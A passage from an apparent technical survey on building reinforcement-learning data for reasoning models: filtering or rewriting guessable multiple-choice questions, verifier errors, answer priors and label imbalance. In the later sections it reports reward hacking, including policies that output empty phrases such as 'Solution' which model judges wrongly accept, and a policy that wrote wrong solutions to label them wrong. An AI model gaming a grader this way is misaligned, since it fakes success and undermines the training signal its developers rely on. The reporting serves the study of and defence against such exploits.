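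Reflection does not report how many questions the filter removed, nor does it report an ablation, which here would be an otherwise identical training run that kept the guessable questions. Its explanation is plausible when training discourages long reasoning, but the company has not shown that guessable questions shortened its own model's reasoning.

### Which developers remove what

Developers often remove guessable questions, but not always because they can be guessed. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) excluded multiple-choice and proof problems because its rule-based verifier had trouble grading them. For multiple-choice problems, the difficulty was probably that the verifier was built for mathematical expressions, and a model may answer with the value of an option instead of its letter. *Ring-lite* (2025) removed multiple-choice, true/false and yes/no questions explicitly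 because models can easily guess them.

Many developers who share the concern about guessing rewrite the questions instead of removing them. Microsoft AI removes a question only if rewriting it fails. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) and *VL-Cogito* (2025), which cover models that work with images, also rewrite questions, as do *UloRL* (2025), on training with very long outputs, and *FEVO* (2025), on finance.

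Other projects keep questions in multiple-choice form. *Vero* (2026), a project on visual reasoning, converted labels such as "Option (C)" to a single letter so that a program could compare them. *Sage-Med* (2026), a paper on a medical model, checked the options and the reference answer before using a question. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, includes no rule about guessable questions in its account of the training data, but it took some of its mathematics problems from Open-Reasoner-Zero, which had already excluded multiple choice.

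| Source | Questions affected | Treatment | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi k1.5* | Multiple choice, true/false, proofs; questions guessed within 8 attempts | Removed | Right answers from wrong reasoning |
| Albalak and colleagues | Multiple choice, true/false, yes/no | Removed, with some multiple choice later rewritten | Guesses give a poor learning signal |
| Hu and colleagues | Multiple choice, proofs | Removed | Hard for the rule-based verifier to grade |
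| *Ring-lite* | Multiple choice, true/false, yes/no | Removed | Easy to guess |
| *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* | Questions that small models guess within 8 attempts | Removed | Easy to guess |
| Reflection | The six types listed above | Removed | Guessing replaces derivation |
| Microsoft AI | Multiple choice, proofs | Rewritten or removed; a small fraction of multiple choice kept | Guessing; proofs are hard to verify |
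| *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* | Multiple choice | Rewritten | Noise from random guessing |
| *UloRL* | Multiple choice, true/false, proofs | Rewritten | Guessing without understanding |
| *VL-Cogito* | Most questions, including multiple choice | Rewritten | Cues in the answer format |
| *FEVO* | Multiple choice in finance | Rewritten | Reward hacking |
| *Vero* | Multiple choice | Kept, with labels standardised | Easier verification |
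| *Sage-Med* | Closed-choice medical questions | Kept after checks | Reliable reference answers |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 22,000 multiple-choice science questions | Kept | None given for the format |

The difficulty filter in *Olmo 3* does not replace a rule about guessing, because it would keep most questions that the model can answer only by blind guessing. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the developers sampled eight rollouts per question and removed questions with a pass rate above 62.5%, meaning at least six correct answers. Blind guessing reaches that level on only about 14% of yes/no questions and 0.4% of four-option questions.

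### What removal costs

The most direct objection to removal is that it discards good problems. One of Big-Math's sources consists of problems from two American mathematics competitions, the AIME and the AMC. Of its 4,070 problems, almost three quarters were multiple choice, and only 78 survived all the filters. Competition organisers write these problems with care, and including answer options doesn't make the mathematics worse. Albalak and colleagues were concerned enough about such losses to rewrite many of the multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones.

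How much this matters depends on whether the lost questions can be replaced. In Microsoft AI's set of more than 5 million science, technology and mathematics problems, 10.6% were originally multiple choice. A developer with a set of that size could drop them all and still have plenty of open-ended problems. Each open-ended replacement of similar difficulty would also train the policy faster, because guessing weakens the update. Without a replacement, the developer loses a question that still favours valid reasoning on average, even if only weakly.

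The results of Hu and colleagues support both sides. They trained on about 129,000 problems, none of them multiple choice, and performance kept improving, so open-ended mathematics was evidently not too scarce for that run. They also found that gains soon stopped when they trained only on small academic datasets such as MATH, but continued with a larger and more varied set. This second finding counts against a strict filter, which reduces both the number and the variety of problems.

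Results from another kind of training loosely support the same conclusion. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025) fine-tuned a model on written solutions to problems with images. The average score was 55.2 without filtering, 54.2 after filtering by length and 51.3 after filtering by difficulty. The paper attributes the lack of improvement to reduced diversity. Neither filter targeted guessable questions, and fine-tuning on written solutions doesn't reward lucky guesses, so the result suggests only that filtering in general can lower scores.

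Outside mathematics, the losses can be much larger. *Teach Me After You Learn It* (2026) uses the reasoning part of SciKnowEval, a science dataset that covers biology, chemistry, materials science and physics at undergraduate level. Every question has four options and a single-letter answer, so a ban on multiple choice would remove the whole set. The researchers found defects, including questions with no valid answer among the options and others where part of the question appeared as an option and was marked correct. They had two language models review every question and removed those on which the models disagreed. This removes faulty questions without dropping a whole subject, but it doesn't make the remaining questions harder to guess.

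Finance has a similar problem. Many of the initial questions in *FEVO* were single- or multiple-choice, and *FEVO* turned them into open-ended ones instead of dropping them. In Reflection's final set, 65% of the questions were mathematics, 17% physics, 11% chemistry and 4% biology. Removing guessable questions suits a set like that better than one meant to teach medicine or law. It is also in tension with the Kimi team's aim of covering many disciplines, because the subjects that depend most on multiple choice lose the most questions.

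Models may also need practice with the multiple-choice format, since many standard tests use it. Microsoft AI kept a small fraction of multiple-choice questions to keep its model familiar with them. The results of Hu and colleagues suggest that this practice isn't essential. Their 32-billion-parameter model, trained without multiple choice, used a tenth of the training steps of a DeepSeek-R1-Zero model built on the same base and outperformed it on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. This shows that a model can do well on such a test without training on the format, but not that leaving out multiple choice helped, because the two runs differed in other ways.

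### Rules without published comparisons

The weakest part of the case for removal is the lack of direct tests. The Kimi team report that eight attempts catch most of the easily hacked questions, but they give no counts for this claim and don't explain how they identified the questions the test missed. Albalak and colleagues report no reinforcement learning run that compares the Big-Math dataset with an unfiltered version. Their figures therefore show how many guessable questions a filter can find, but not whether removing them trains a model to reason better.

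Cost may explain the gap. The Olmo developers write that their reinforcement learning experiments were too long and expensive for them to test every choice of data and algorithm. Removing a doubtful type of question is much cheaper than training two large models to find out whether such questions do harm.

Widespread adoption is weak evidence that removal works, partly because some of the decisions aren't independent. *Prefix Sliding* took its test from Kimi, and developers who reuse Open-Reasoner-Zero inherit its exclusions. Hu and colleagues made those exclusions for the sake of the verifier, not because of a view about guessing.

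Comparing one run with guessable questions to one without them would not be a convincing test, because removing these questions also changes the training set's size, mix of subjects and difficulty, any of which could affect the result. A fairer control would remove the same number of open-ended questions instead, matched by subject and difficulty, and give both runs the same number of rollouts. Difficulty would have to be measured by something other than the raw pass rate, which guessing inflates.

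## The case for rewriting questions in open form

Removing a multiple-choice question may discard a good problem. Developers who rewrite such questions argue that only the list of options is harmful, because it lets a policy choose an answer it could not have produced. Without the list, a policy given a problem about x² − y² = 2001 has to work out the answer, 1440, itself.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested how much a list of options gives away. They took SimpleQA, a set of factual questions without options, and added five plausible wrong answers to each correct one. A model that guessed blindly whenever it did not know the answer would score

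score with options = open-ended accuracy + (1 − open-ended accuracy) / 6

The models consistently scored higher than this, so they gained more from the options than random guessing can explain. For example, Qwen2.5-72B had to give the date of a resolution in South Dakota's legislature. Without options, it wrongly answered 18 February 2021. With six dates to choose from, it correctly picked 24 February 2022. Both times it falsely claimed to have checked the legislature's records.

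When ByteDance prepared the data for *Seed1.5-Thinking*, it turned multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer questions to rule out guessing, and ended up with 100,000 problems in mathematics and science. Mistral also rewrote multiple-choice questions for its first reasoning model, but *Magistral* (2025) gives different reasons: more robust verification and harder problems. Although a letter is easy to check, Mistral's verifier compares mathematical expressions and probably worked best when every answer had that form.

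Rewriting can also turn one question into several. *FEVO* used DeepSeek-R1 to rewrite finance questions, sometimes building several open-ended questions from the different options of one original, and kept the 32,000 that were clear, checkable, solvable and complete. Questions built from the same original overlap, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. A question built around a wrong option may also need a new reference answer, which the original answer key does not supply.

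### Rewriting 117,000 mathematics problems

Albalak and colleagues published the most detailed account of rewriting for mathematics. They did not want to lose the human-written competition problems that their filters had removed, so they had Llama-3.1-405B process the multiple-choice questions in four steps:

1. Extract the key information: the mathematical concept, the details of the problem, a plan for removing the options and a format for the answer, such as a volume in cubic centimetres.
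2. Rewrite the question using this information.
3. Judge whether the new question has escaped the multiple-choice format, preserves all the original information without additions, states the answer format clearly and makes sense without the options.
4. Verify that the output contains everything the earlier steps should have produced.

One successfully rewritten question originally asked for the sum of the prime factors of 2010, with the options 67, 75, 77, 201 and 210. The new version asks for the sum as a single integer. The factors are 2, 3, 5 and 67, so the answer is 77. A blind guess had a 20% chance of being right in the original version, but is almost never right in the new one.

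A failed rewrite shows why the third step matters. The original question defined two weighted averages, y₁ and y₂, of the positive numbers x₁ and x₂, and asked whether x₁x₂ was greater than, equal to or less than y₁y₂, with "cannot be determined" as a fourth option. The rewrite asked for the same comparison and told the solver to answer with >, < or =, which would have raised the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%. The model rejected it because the question still had only a few possible answers. A better rewrite would have asked for the difference y₁y₂ − x₁x₂ as a formula.

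| Stage | Questions left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as multiple choice | 117,018 | |
| Passed judgement and verification | 88,983 | 76% |
| Passed the solvability test | 48,698 | 55% |
| Passed the filters used for the rest of Big-Math | 47,010 | 97% |

The solvability test removed the most questions. Llama-3.1-8B attempted each one eight times and Llama-3.1-405B three times. A question stayed only if at least one attempt matched the reference answer and the smaller model did not succeed every time. If no attempt matched, Albalak and colleagues could not tell whether the question was too hard or the rewrite had made the reference answer invalid, so they dropped it. The test can therefore also drop valid hard questions. If the larger model has a 10% chance of solving a question on each attempt and the smaller one never solves it, the question has only a 27% chance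 of being kept.

The test also doesn't exclude rewrites that remain guessable. On a question with three possible answers, at least one of 11 blind guesses is correct 99% of the time. Two other checks can catch such a question, but both may miss it. In the judgement step, the model assessed its own rewrites, so it may have missed the same problem twice. The rewrites then went through Big-Math's usual filters, which check for labelled options and for true/false and yes/no questions but may miss other questions with few possible answers.

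The yield varied by source. Rewriting recovered 63% of the multiple-choice problems from the AMC and AIME competitions and 71% of those from olympiad collections, but only 36% of those from Chinese school examinations. School problems are probably easier, and the test removed any that the smaller model always solved. Many of the rewritten problems are still hard. Llama-3.1-8B solved about a third of them in fewer than 20% of attempts, a share similar to that in the rest of Big-Math. For competition mathematics, rewriting meets the main objection to removing multiple-choice problems, because it saves most of the problems that a filter would lose.

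### Matching the rewrite to the answer

Mathematics problems usually have a number or a formula as their answer, but questions from other subjects may have a name, a sentence or a choice between statements. ReVeL (Rewrite and Verify by LLM), a pipeline by Liu and colleagues, therefore sorts questions by the kind of answer they need before rewriting them. Simple rules pick out the numeric questions, and a language model sorts the rest into three types. Each type has its own rewriting prompt and method of checking answers.

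| Type | Original question | Rewritten question | Reference answer | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | The efficiency and power needs of a refrigeration cycle, with pairs of values as options | The same, with the power in kilowatts and the answer as two numbers separated by a comma | 4.87, 30.8 | Rules |
| Keyword | The manufacturer of the vehicle in a picture, with four brands and "not shown" as options | The same, without options | BMW, Bayerische Motoren Werke or BMW AG | Rules |
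| Open answer | "Goya created this work while", with four possible endings | What professional position Goya held when he created the work | Working as the court painter to the king of Spain | Model judge |
| Per-option | What a car in a driving scene will do, with five descriptions as options | Whether each of the five descriptions is true or false | True, False, False, False, False | Rules |

The pipeline aims to use a model judge as little as possible, because a judge costs more to run than a rule and is less consistent. After Liu and colleagues applied the pipeline to four benchmarks, rules could check between 72% and 96% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. The highest figure comes from EMMA, a set of physics and chemistry questions with images, but half of the EMMA questions became per-option questions. Some of these ask about chemical structures written as strings of symbols,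 which Liu and colleagues did not trust a model to compare. The per-option format still shows the policy every option, so the policy answers in a different way but does not have to produce the answer itself.

Liu and colleagues tested the checks on 600 responses from three models, comparing ReVeL's mix of rules and model judging with a model judge alone.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, ReVeL | Accuracy, judge alone | Wrong answers accepted, ReVeL | Wrong answers accepted, judge alone |
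|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| MME-RealWorld | 98.0% | 95.9% | 0% | 1.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 100% | 95.8% | 0% | 3.2% |
| MMMU | 96.0% | 97.3% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Overall | 98.5% | 97.3% | 0.3% | 2.0% |

The overall difference in accuracy is about 9 errors against 16, which is small enough to be chance. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, the judge alone did slightly better. It accepted every correct answer, while ReVeL rejected about 7% of them. The rules mainly make grading stricter, so fewer wrong answers are accepted but a right one is sometimes rejected because the policy phrased it unexpectedly. Both methods accept far fewer than 25% of wrong answers, the rate at which blind guesses succeed on a four-option question.

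### Questions that need their options

Many multiple-choice questions do not work without their options. Liu and colleagues used a language model to check how many would. The model first rejected questions that were incomplete, subjective or too vague without the options, and then those that would have several different correct answers. Only 48.9% of 1,000 questions sampled from MMLU-Pro passed, and only 44.1% of the 900 in MMMU's validation set.

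The rejected questions mostly fit one of four descriptions:

- Some refer to the options directly, as in "Which of the following statements are true?"
- Some are unfinished sentences, such as "The letter E in the diagram represents".
- Some ask for an opinion, such as which choice is best.
- Some have many correct answers, of which the options include only one.

In *NEMOTRON-CROSSTHINK*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) used the simpler method of deleting the options. Their data included about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They discarded questions that were incomplete without the options, such as one asking "which of the following ways" people can use to file taxes. They also discarded questions with answers longer than ten words, because their verifier compared strings of text. They report an average gain of 1.21 points from using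 only open-ended questions instead of a mixture of formats.

Rewording saves many questions that would be lost if their options were simply deleted. ReVeL had to turn only about 20% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 18% of the MMMU questions into per-option questions. The other four fifths received a version without options, although fewer than half would have worked without them as originally worded. Deleting the options from the Goya question, for example, would ruin it, because "Goya created this work while" could end in many true ways.

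The per-option format makes the remaining questions usable, but it keeps the options. Five true/false judgements have 32 possible combinations, but a policy that knows exactly one statement is true has only five to consider. It is doubtful that this counts as an open-ended question, and a developer who wants to stop a policy from answering by elimination would have reason to leave such questions out.

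### How rewriting changes the question

Guo and colleagues, who prefer to keep the options, warn that a model may alter a question's meaning or invent details while rewriting it. The published examples suggest that the new wording can also subtly restore some of the help the options gave. One rewritten question, for example, is what "professional position" Goya held. This shows that the answer is a job, which rules out two of the original options, exile in England and study in Rome.

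Removing the answer options does not guarantee a large answer space. In one example from ReVeL's prompts, the original question asks which statement about the geometry of a glycinium ion is true, and the correct option says that both carbon atoms and both oxygen atoms lie in the same plane. The rewritten question asks for the spatial arrangement of those four atoms and accepts "planar" or "same plane". This wording tells the solver which atoms matter, and few other words could describe the arrangement of four atoms, so a policy that always answered "planar" to such questions would often be right.

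Options can also clarify an ambiguous question. The sum of the prime factors of 12, for example, is 5 if 2 is counted once and 7 if it is counted twice. If the options include 7 but not 5, solvers know to count 2 twice. An open-ended version has to say whether to count repeated factors, or the verifier will mark a reasonable answer wrong. The problem about 2010 avoids this ambiguity because 2010 has no repeated prime factors.

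Even a faithful rewrite usually makes a question harder. GPT-5 scored 79.2% on MMMU with options but 59.5% on Liu and colleagues' open-form versions. Mistral counts the added difficulty as an advantage, and it may be one for a strong policy. But a weak policy may fail every rollout on the open version, in which case it learns nothing from the question under GRPO.

*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) does the opposite, rewriting hard open-ended questions as multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions so that the policy earns rewards more often. Some of the additional rewards will come from lucky guesses, but others may come from valid solutions that the options helped the policy complete, for instance by letting it test each candidate. The best format may therefore depend on how close the policy is to solving the question.

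### Fewer lucky rewards, more checking errors

When the policy writes out its answer instead of choosing a letter, the verifier must recognise every acceptable way of writing it. A range such as "1.30 ~ 40.45" could also be written with a dash, with the word "to" or in mathematical notation, and Liu and colleagues attribute most of ReVeL's remaining errors to variations like these. Akter and colleagues acknowledge that their exact matching would reject a reasonable paraphrase of "Sky is blue".

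Model judges handle such variety better. ByteDance first used a model that compared the policy's answer with the reference and output yes or no. It sometimes changed its verdict on equivalent answers such as 2¹⁹ and 524288, so ByteDance trained a second verifier to reason before deciding. On 456 difficult cases labelled by people, the first was right 82.7% of the time and the second 99.3%. These cases came from those the first handled unreliably, so the gap is smaller on ordinary answers, where both exceeded 98%. The second also used much more computing power.

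Lucky rewards and checking errors both lower J, the verifier's acceptance rate for good responses minus its rate for bad ones, so we can use J to compare them. The table below gives J and the resulting advantage gap in GRPO, J/σ. It assumes that blind guesses on open-ended questions always fail. The last two rows use the worst figures that Gupta and Joshi report for rule-based checking of general science questions and for a model judge in mathematics. They assume that each verifier makes only one type of error.

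| Question and check | Valid reasoning rewarded | Invalid reasoning rewarded | J | Gap at v = 5% | Gap at v = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, letters compared | 100% | 25% | 0.75 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Open-ended, ReVeL | 96.8% | 0.3% | 0.97 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Open-ended, judge alone in the ReVeL test | 96.4% | 2.0% | 0.94 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Open-ended, strict rules | 35% | 0% | 0.35 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
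| Open-ended, lenient judge | 100% | 33.6% | 0.66 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Rewriting multiple-choice questions in open form strengthens the training signal when the verifier is accurate, especially on questions the policy rarely solves. On these hard questions, strict rules that reject two thirds of correct answers still give a stronger signal than multiple choice, but they give a weaker one on questions the policy solves half the time. A lenient judge gives a weaker signal than multiple choice on both kinds of question. For hard questions, a strict verifier is therefore usually a better choice than a lenient one.

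The figures for strict rules are somewhat too favorable because they apply to large groups. With eight rollouts and v = 5%, a group contains both passes and failures only 13% of the time, so the policy learns nothing from most groups. The table also uses the same v for every format, although a policy usually solves fewer questions without answer options.

A more serious problem is that a policy can learn to exploit the judge. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted these responses as correct even though it was given the reference answer. On a set of exam questions from many subjects, it accepted the single word "Solution" 69% of the time. Other judges, including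 GPT-4o and Claude 4, also accepted empty phrases or punctuation on some test sets, though often at much lower rates.

A phrase that the judge wrongly accepts is a worse problem than lucky guessing on a multiple-choice question, because training cannot improve the odds of a blind guess, but a policy that discovers such a phrase can use it on every question. At a success rate of 69%, the phrase yields more reward on average than trying to solve any question the policy gets right less than 69% of the time. The error rates in the ReVeL test are weak evidence about this risk, because they come from ordinary responses by models that had not trained against the judge.

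Zhao and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by adding 20,000 empty openings, labelled as wrong, to their judges' training data. Their smaller judge accepted the ten phrases they tested only 0.1% of the time on average, and its accuracy on ordinary answers stayed close to that of much larger models. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt also helped, especially in mathematics. Prompting an untrained judge to reason first did not help reliably, and it made a smaller version of Qwen2.5 easier to exploit. ByteDance found that reasoning made its verifier harder to exploit, but ByteDance had trained that verifier specifically to judge answers.

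None of these defences guarantees that a policy won't find another phrase that a judge will wrongly accept. Zhao and colleagues found that judges could also accept wording similar to the known phrases. For example, GPT-4o accepted "mental process" as an answer to 16% of a set of school mathematics problems. It is therefore safest to convert questions whose answers a rule can check reliably. These are more common in mathematics than in subjects such as law and medicine, where developers have the most multiple-choice questions.

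## Small integers, common values and unbalanced labels

Rule-based checkers verify integers more reliably than other kinds of answer, so a developer who rewrites questions in open form has good reason to prefer problems with integer answers. But some integer answers are easy to guess. A question about the rank of a 3 × 3 matrix lists no options, but the rank can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and it is 0 only if every entry is zero. Other open-form questions also have few possible answers. A question about whether a number is odd or even has two, and the probability of an event when two fair coins are tossed must be 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1.

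Other questions have infinitely many possible answers but few plausible ones. An example is "Find all positive integers n for which n + 1 divides n² + 1." Since n² + 1 = (n + 1)(n − 1) + 2, n + 1 must divide 2, so the only solution is n = 1. A policy can get the same answer by testing only the numbers from 1 to 4, without ruling out larger ones. Problems of this kind often have one or two small solutions or none, so testing small cases is a good way to guess.

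Logic puzzles can have small answer spaces too. In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, the solver works out which people always tell the truth and which always lie. The training data in *Where Groups Split* (2026) include 3,200 such puzzles with three to five people. A puzzle has 8 possible answers with three people and 32 with five, so a blind guess is right between 3.1% and 12.5% of the time.

### Two measures of an answer prior

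Let P(a) be the share of questions in a set whose correct answer is a. Two simple strategies then measure how much a policy can score without reading the questions:

best constant guess = max P(a)

proportional guess = sum of P(a)²

The constant guesser always gives the most common answer. The proportional guesser gives each answer *a* with probability P(*a*), the fraction of problems in the set whose correct answer is *a*. When it guesses *a*, it is right with probability P(*a*).

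Suppose the correct answer is 0 for 15% of the questions, 1 for 20% and 2 for 15%, and the answers to the other half are spread thinly over many values. Always answering "1" scores 20%. Guessing each value in proportion to how often it is correct scores 0.15² + 0.20² + 0.15², or about 8.5%. If the other half were spread evenly over 100 values, at 0.5% each, they would add only 0.25 percentage points to that score.

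No strategy that ignores the question can beat the best constant guess, because its score is a weighted average of the P(a). Training pushes a blind guesser towards that limit. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantage of answer a is P(a) minus the policy's overall score. A proportional guesser in the example scores about 8.5%, so training makes it guess 0, 1 and 2 more often and every other answer less often. Once the policy guesses equally among those three, it scores 16.7%, and only "1" still has a positive advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to answers that the policy rarely guesses, so GRPO may leave the policy guessing several values instead of one.

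Both measures can hide guessable questions if a developer computes them only for the whole set. Suppose a set of 10,000 questions includes 100 about matrix ranks, 60 of which have the answer 2. Those 60 add only 0.6 percentage points to the overall frequency of "2", but a policy that answers "2" whenever a question contains the word "rank" is right on 60% of the matrix rank questions.

### How often common answers recur

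Wang and colleagues found that the ten most common answers in the MATH training set account for 20.6% of the problems, and the hundred most common for about half. A policy that picks at random among the ten would score only about 2.1%, not the 20.6% that Wang and colleagues present as its score. Always answering "2" would score higher, at 2.69%.

The prior is stronger among problems with small integer answers. About 24% of the problems have an integer answer between −10 and 10, and "2" is correct for 11% of these, more than twice the 4.76% expected from a uniform guess over the 21 integers. The uniform rate therefore understates how guessable these problems are.

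Answers with few possible values are most common among the easiest problems, at 69.2% of the lowest difficulty level and 45.9% of the highest. Wang and colleagues infer that guessing distorts training most at the start, when a policy solves mainly easy problems. This is right only while the policy still fails many of those problems, because small answer spaces do more harm on problems that the policy rarely solves. At a guess rate of 11%, guesses account for 3% of the rewards on a problem that the policy solves validly in 80% of rollouts, but 68% on one that it solves validly in 5%.

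The AIME avoids most of this because its answers range from 0 to 999. The odds of guessing correctly are still slightly better than one in a thousand. Khovanova (2012) explains in *Approaching the AIME Strategically* that a problem with the answer 10 is easier to write than one with the answer 731, though the designers try hard to spread the answers out. If AIME answers were distributed like those in MATH, always answering "2" would be right 27 times in a thousand. Khovanova also points out that a contestant who notices that the answer must be divisible by 10 has a 1 in 100 chance of guessing it. A policy that partly solves a problem can narrow the answer space in the same way.

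### Why developers convert answers to integers

Mathematics answers can be numbers, formulas or expressions, and rules that parse them all are hard to write. *DAPO* (2025) followed the AIME and chose or altered problems so that every answer was an integer. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model changed the question to ask for a + b + c. The final set has about 17,000 problems. ByteDance did the same, where possible, to some of the mathematics problems for *Seed1.5-Thinking*.

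Integer answers largely avoid the errors of model judges, but converting an answer to an integer cannot make it harder to guess. Each original answer becomes exactly one integer, so the best constant guess scores at least as well as before. Different answers can also become the same integer. If a problem asks for a + b + c, where the original answer is (a + √b)/c, then (1 + √5)/2 and 2 + √5 both become 8, and a policy that swaps a and c is rewarded for a wrong answer. The new wording also reveals the form of the answer, so a policy can look for a quadratic equation.

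Neither developer reports how often each integer occurs, but the public DAPO problems include some with very small answers. A puzzle about flipping coins in a circle has the answer 2, and one about seven numbered boxes has the answer 3.

The way a verifier extracts answers can make small integers even easier to match by chance. In *Where Groups Split*, the verifier for the DAPO problems takes the last integer in a box or, if the response has no box, the last integer anywhere in it. A rollout that breaks off mid-calculation can therefore earn a reward if the last integer it wrote happens to match the answer. This is much more likely when the answer is 2 than when it is 1440.

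### Asking for a larger answer

The answer to an AIME problem is often m + n, where m/n is a fraction in lowest terms. In a 1984 problem, reproduced in the dataset *aime filtered*, a gardener plants three maples, four oaks and five birches in random order. The probability that no two birches are adjacent is 7/99, so the answer is 106. This is hard to guess because the probability could have been any of many fractions, and m + n preserves most of that variety. The sum doesn't make guessing harder when the fraction is probably ½, because a policy can guess 3 instead. It also gives ¼ and ⅔ the same answer, 5.

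The new question makes guessing harder only if it asks for something the old answer did not contain. The rewrites in this table are invented.

| Small answer space | Answer | Larger answer space | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many pairs of positive whole numbers satisfy x² − y² = 2001? | 4 | What is the sum of all possible values of x? | 1440 |
| For which positive n does n + 1 divide n² + 1? | 1 | What is the sum of all positive n for which n + 1 divides n² + 99? | 208 |
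| What is the rank of the matrix with rows (2, 7, 1), (5, 3, 4) and (61, 54, 47)? | 2 | For which t does the matrix with rows (2, 7, 1), (5, 3, 4) and (61, 54, t) have rank 2? | 47 |
| Is the 80th triangular number odd or even? | Even | What is the 80th triangular number? | 3240 |

Someone has to calculate and check a new reference answer for each rewrite. Some rewrites also change the skill involved. In the matrix question, the solver now has to find an unknown entry, and in the odd-or-even version, the solver can answer without working out how large the triangular number is.

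Another way to enlarge the answer space is to require several small answers at once. Each person added to a knights-and-knaves puzzle doubles the number of possible answers, so a puzzle with seven people has 128 and a blind guess succeeds 0.8% of the time. Combining five yes/no questions works less well if the labels are unbalanced. When 70% of the answers are "yes", answering "yes" to all five succeeds 17% of the time, compared with 3% when the labels are balanced. Combining questions also makes it harder to succeed by solving them, since a solver that is right 80% of the time on each question gets all five right only 33% of the time.

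### Dropping common answers

A developer can also filter out questions with unusually common answers, as Reflection does. In the example with 0, 1 and 2, dropping every question with one of those answers would lower the accuracy of the best constant guess from 20% to 1%, if the remaining answers were spread evenly over a hundred values, but it would also discard half the set. A policy trained on the rest would never earn a reward for answering 0, 1 or 2, so it might learn to avoid those answers even when they are correct.

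A cap has less of this side effect. Out of 1,000 questions, keeping ten questions for each of the three common answers would leave 530, and the best constant guess would score 1.9%. Neither a cap nor a ban reliably removes matrix-rank questions, whose answers are guessable because of what the questions ask, not because "2" is common overall. Reflection has a separate rule for those questions.

Test designers have set stricter rules than most developers of training data. The answers in BeyondAIME, ByteDance's 100-problem test described in *Seed1.5-Thinking*, can be integers of any size, but ByteDance banned trivial answers such as numbers that appear in the problem statement, so a policy that copies a number from the question will be wrong. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson, 2024), a test of research-level mathematics, requires the chance of guessing an answer without doing the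 mathematics to be below 1%. Its answers are large numbers or complex mathematical objects, and reviewers check each problem for shortcuts.

Applying the same limit to training data would exclude about a third of the MATH training problems, based on the guess rates that Wang and colleagues calculate. Most of the excluded problems have small integers or simple fractions as answers. The limit would still be too loose for the hardest questions. If a policy reasons validly in 2% of rollouts and guesses correctly in 1% of the others, about a third of its rewards are spurious. When FrontierMath appeared, none of the six models that Besiroglu and colleagues tested solved more than 2% of it.

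### When one label dominates

If 70% of the answers in a yes/no set are "yes", always answering "yes" scores 70%, and randomly guessing "yes" 70% of the time scores 58% on average. Balancing the labels lowers both scores only to 50%.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, show how training moves a policy towards the common label. They trained models both to solve mathematics problems and to judge whether a solution was right, with a reward for each correct verdict. Let c be the share of solutions that are right, R the share of right solutions that the model recognises as right, and W the share of wrong solutions that it recognises as wrong. Then

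share of correct verdicts = c × R + (1 − c) × W

An unsure model can raise W by saying "wrong" more often, but this lowers R. If R falls by one point for each point W rises, the share of correct verdicts changes by 1 − 2c points. For Qwen2.5-7B, c was about 10% early in training and 45% late, so this exchange added about 0.8 points at first and still added about 0.1 points near the end.

The imbalance did moderate damage in this experiment. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the model trained on unbalanced verdicts judged 74.9% of them correctly. Training on one right and one wrong solution per question raised this to 78.6%, and the model's accuracy at solving problems rose from 57.3% to 59.3%.

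Yang and colleagues also tried leaving the data unbalanced and giving larger rewards for the rarer label, which reached 77.4%. At c = 10%, a correct "right" earned 3.5 and a correct "wrong" 0.39, so always answering "right" and always answering "wrong" both earned 0.35 on average. In ordinary GRPO this weighting would have no effect. All the rollouts in a group judge the same solution and so share a correct label, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. The weighting could work here because each group contained both verdicts and solutions.

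A policy that produces its own questions can also create the imbalance. In one run, Yang and colleagues had the model judge solutions it had just written and rewarded only the verdicts. The model seems to have learned to write wrong solutions and label them all wrong, which is much easier than solving problems. Training on a fixed set of solutions worked much better. Fresh solutions were no longer a problem when they earned rewards too.

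Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, report a case closer to full collapse onto the more common label. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient would be readmitted, which happened in 22% of cases. After reinforcement learning without balanced labels, the model predicted readmission in only 6% of cases. Its macro-F1, which weights both labels equally, was 0.620 before reinforcement learning. It fell to 0.586 after training without balanced labels and rose to 0.652 with them.

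A reward for accuracy favors this collapse. Suppose a model correctly identifies half of the patients who are readmitted and 78% of those who are not. Its average accuracy over the two labels is 64%, about the same as that of the best model in the study. But because most patients are not readmitted, it is right in only 72% of all cases, while a model that always predicts "no" is right in 78%.

Imbalance alone did not cause a collapse. Zhou and colleagues also trained models on legal contracts, where the rarest of three labels made up only 11% of cases, and on the acceptance of research papers, where the rarer label made up 37%. Leaving the labels unbalanced changed macro-F1 by less than 0.01 on either task. The models already scored about 0.82 on both tasks before reinforcement learning, so they probably received more reward by basing their answers on the text than they would have by favoring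 one label.

GRPO can do little to correct a collapsed policy, because all the rollouts in a group give the same label and earn the same reward. Even before reinforcement learning, only 21.9% of the questions about research papers produced groups with both passes and failures. Zhou and colleagues therefore balance the labels after filtering by difficulty. They sample extra questions for each label, drop the groups in which all the rewards are equal, and take the same number of questions per label from the rest. When they balanced the labels but skipped the filter, the questions that produced an update were still unbalanced, and the model swung between overpredicting one label and the other.

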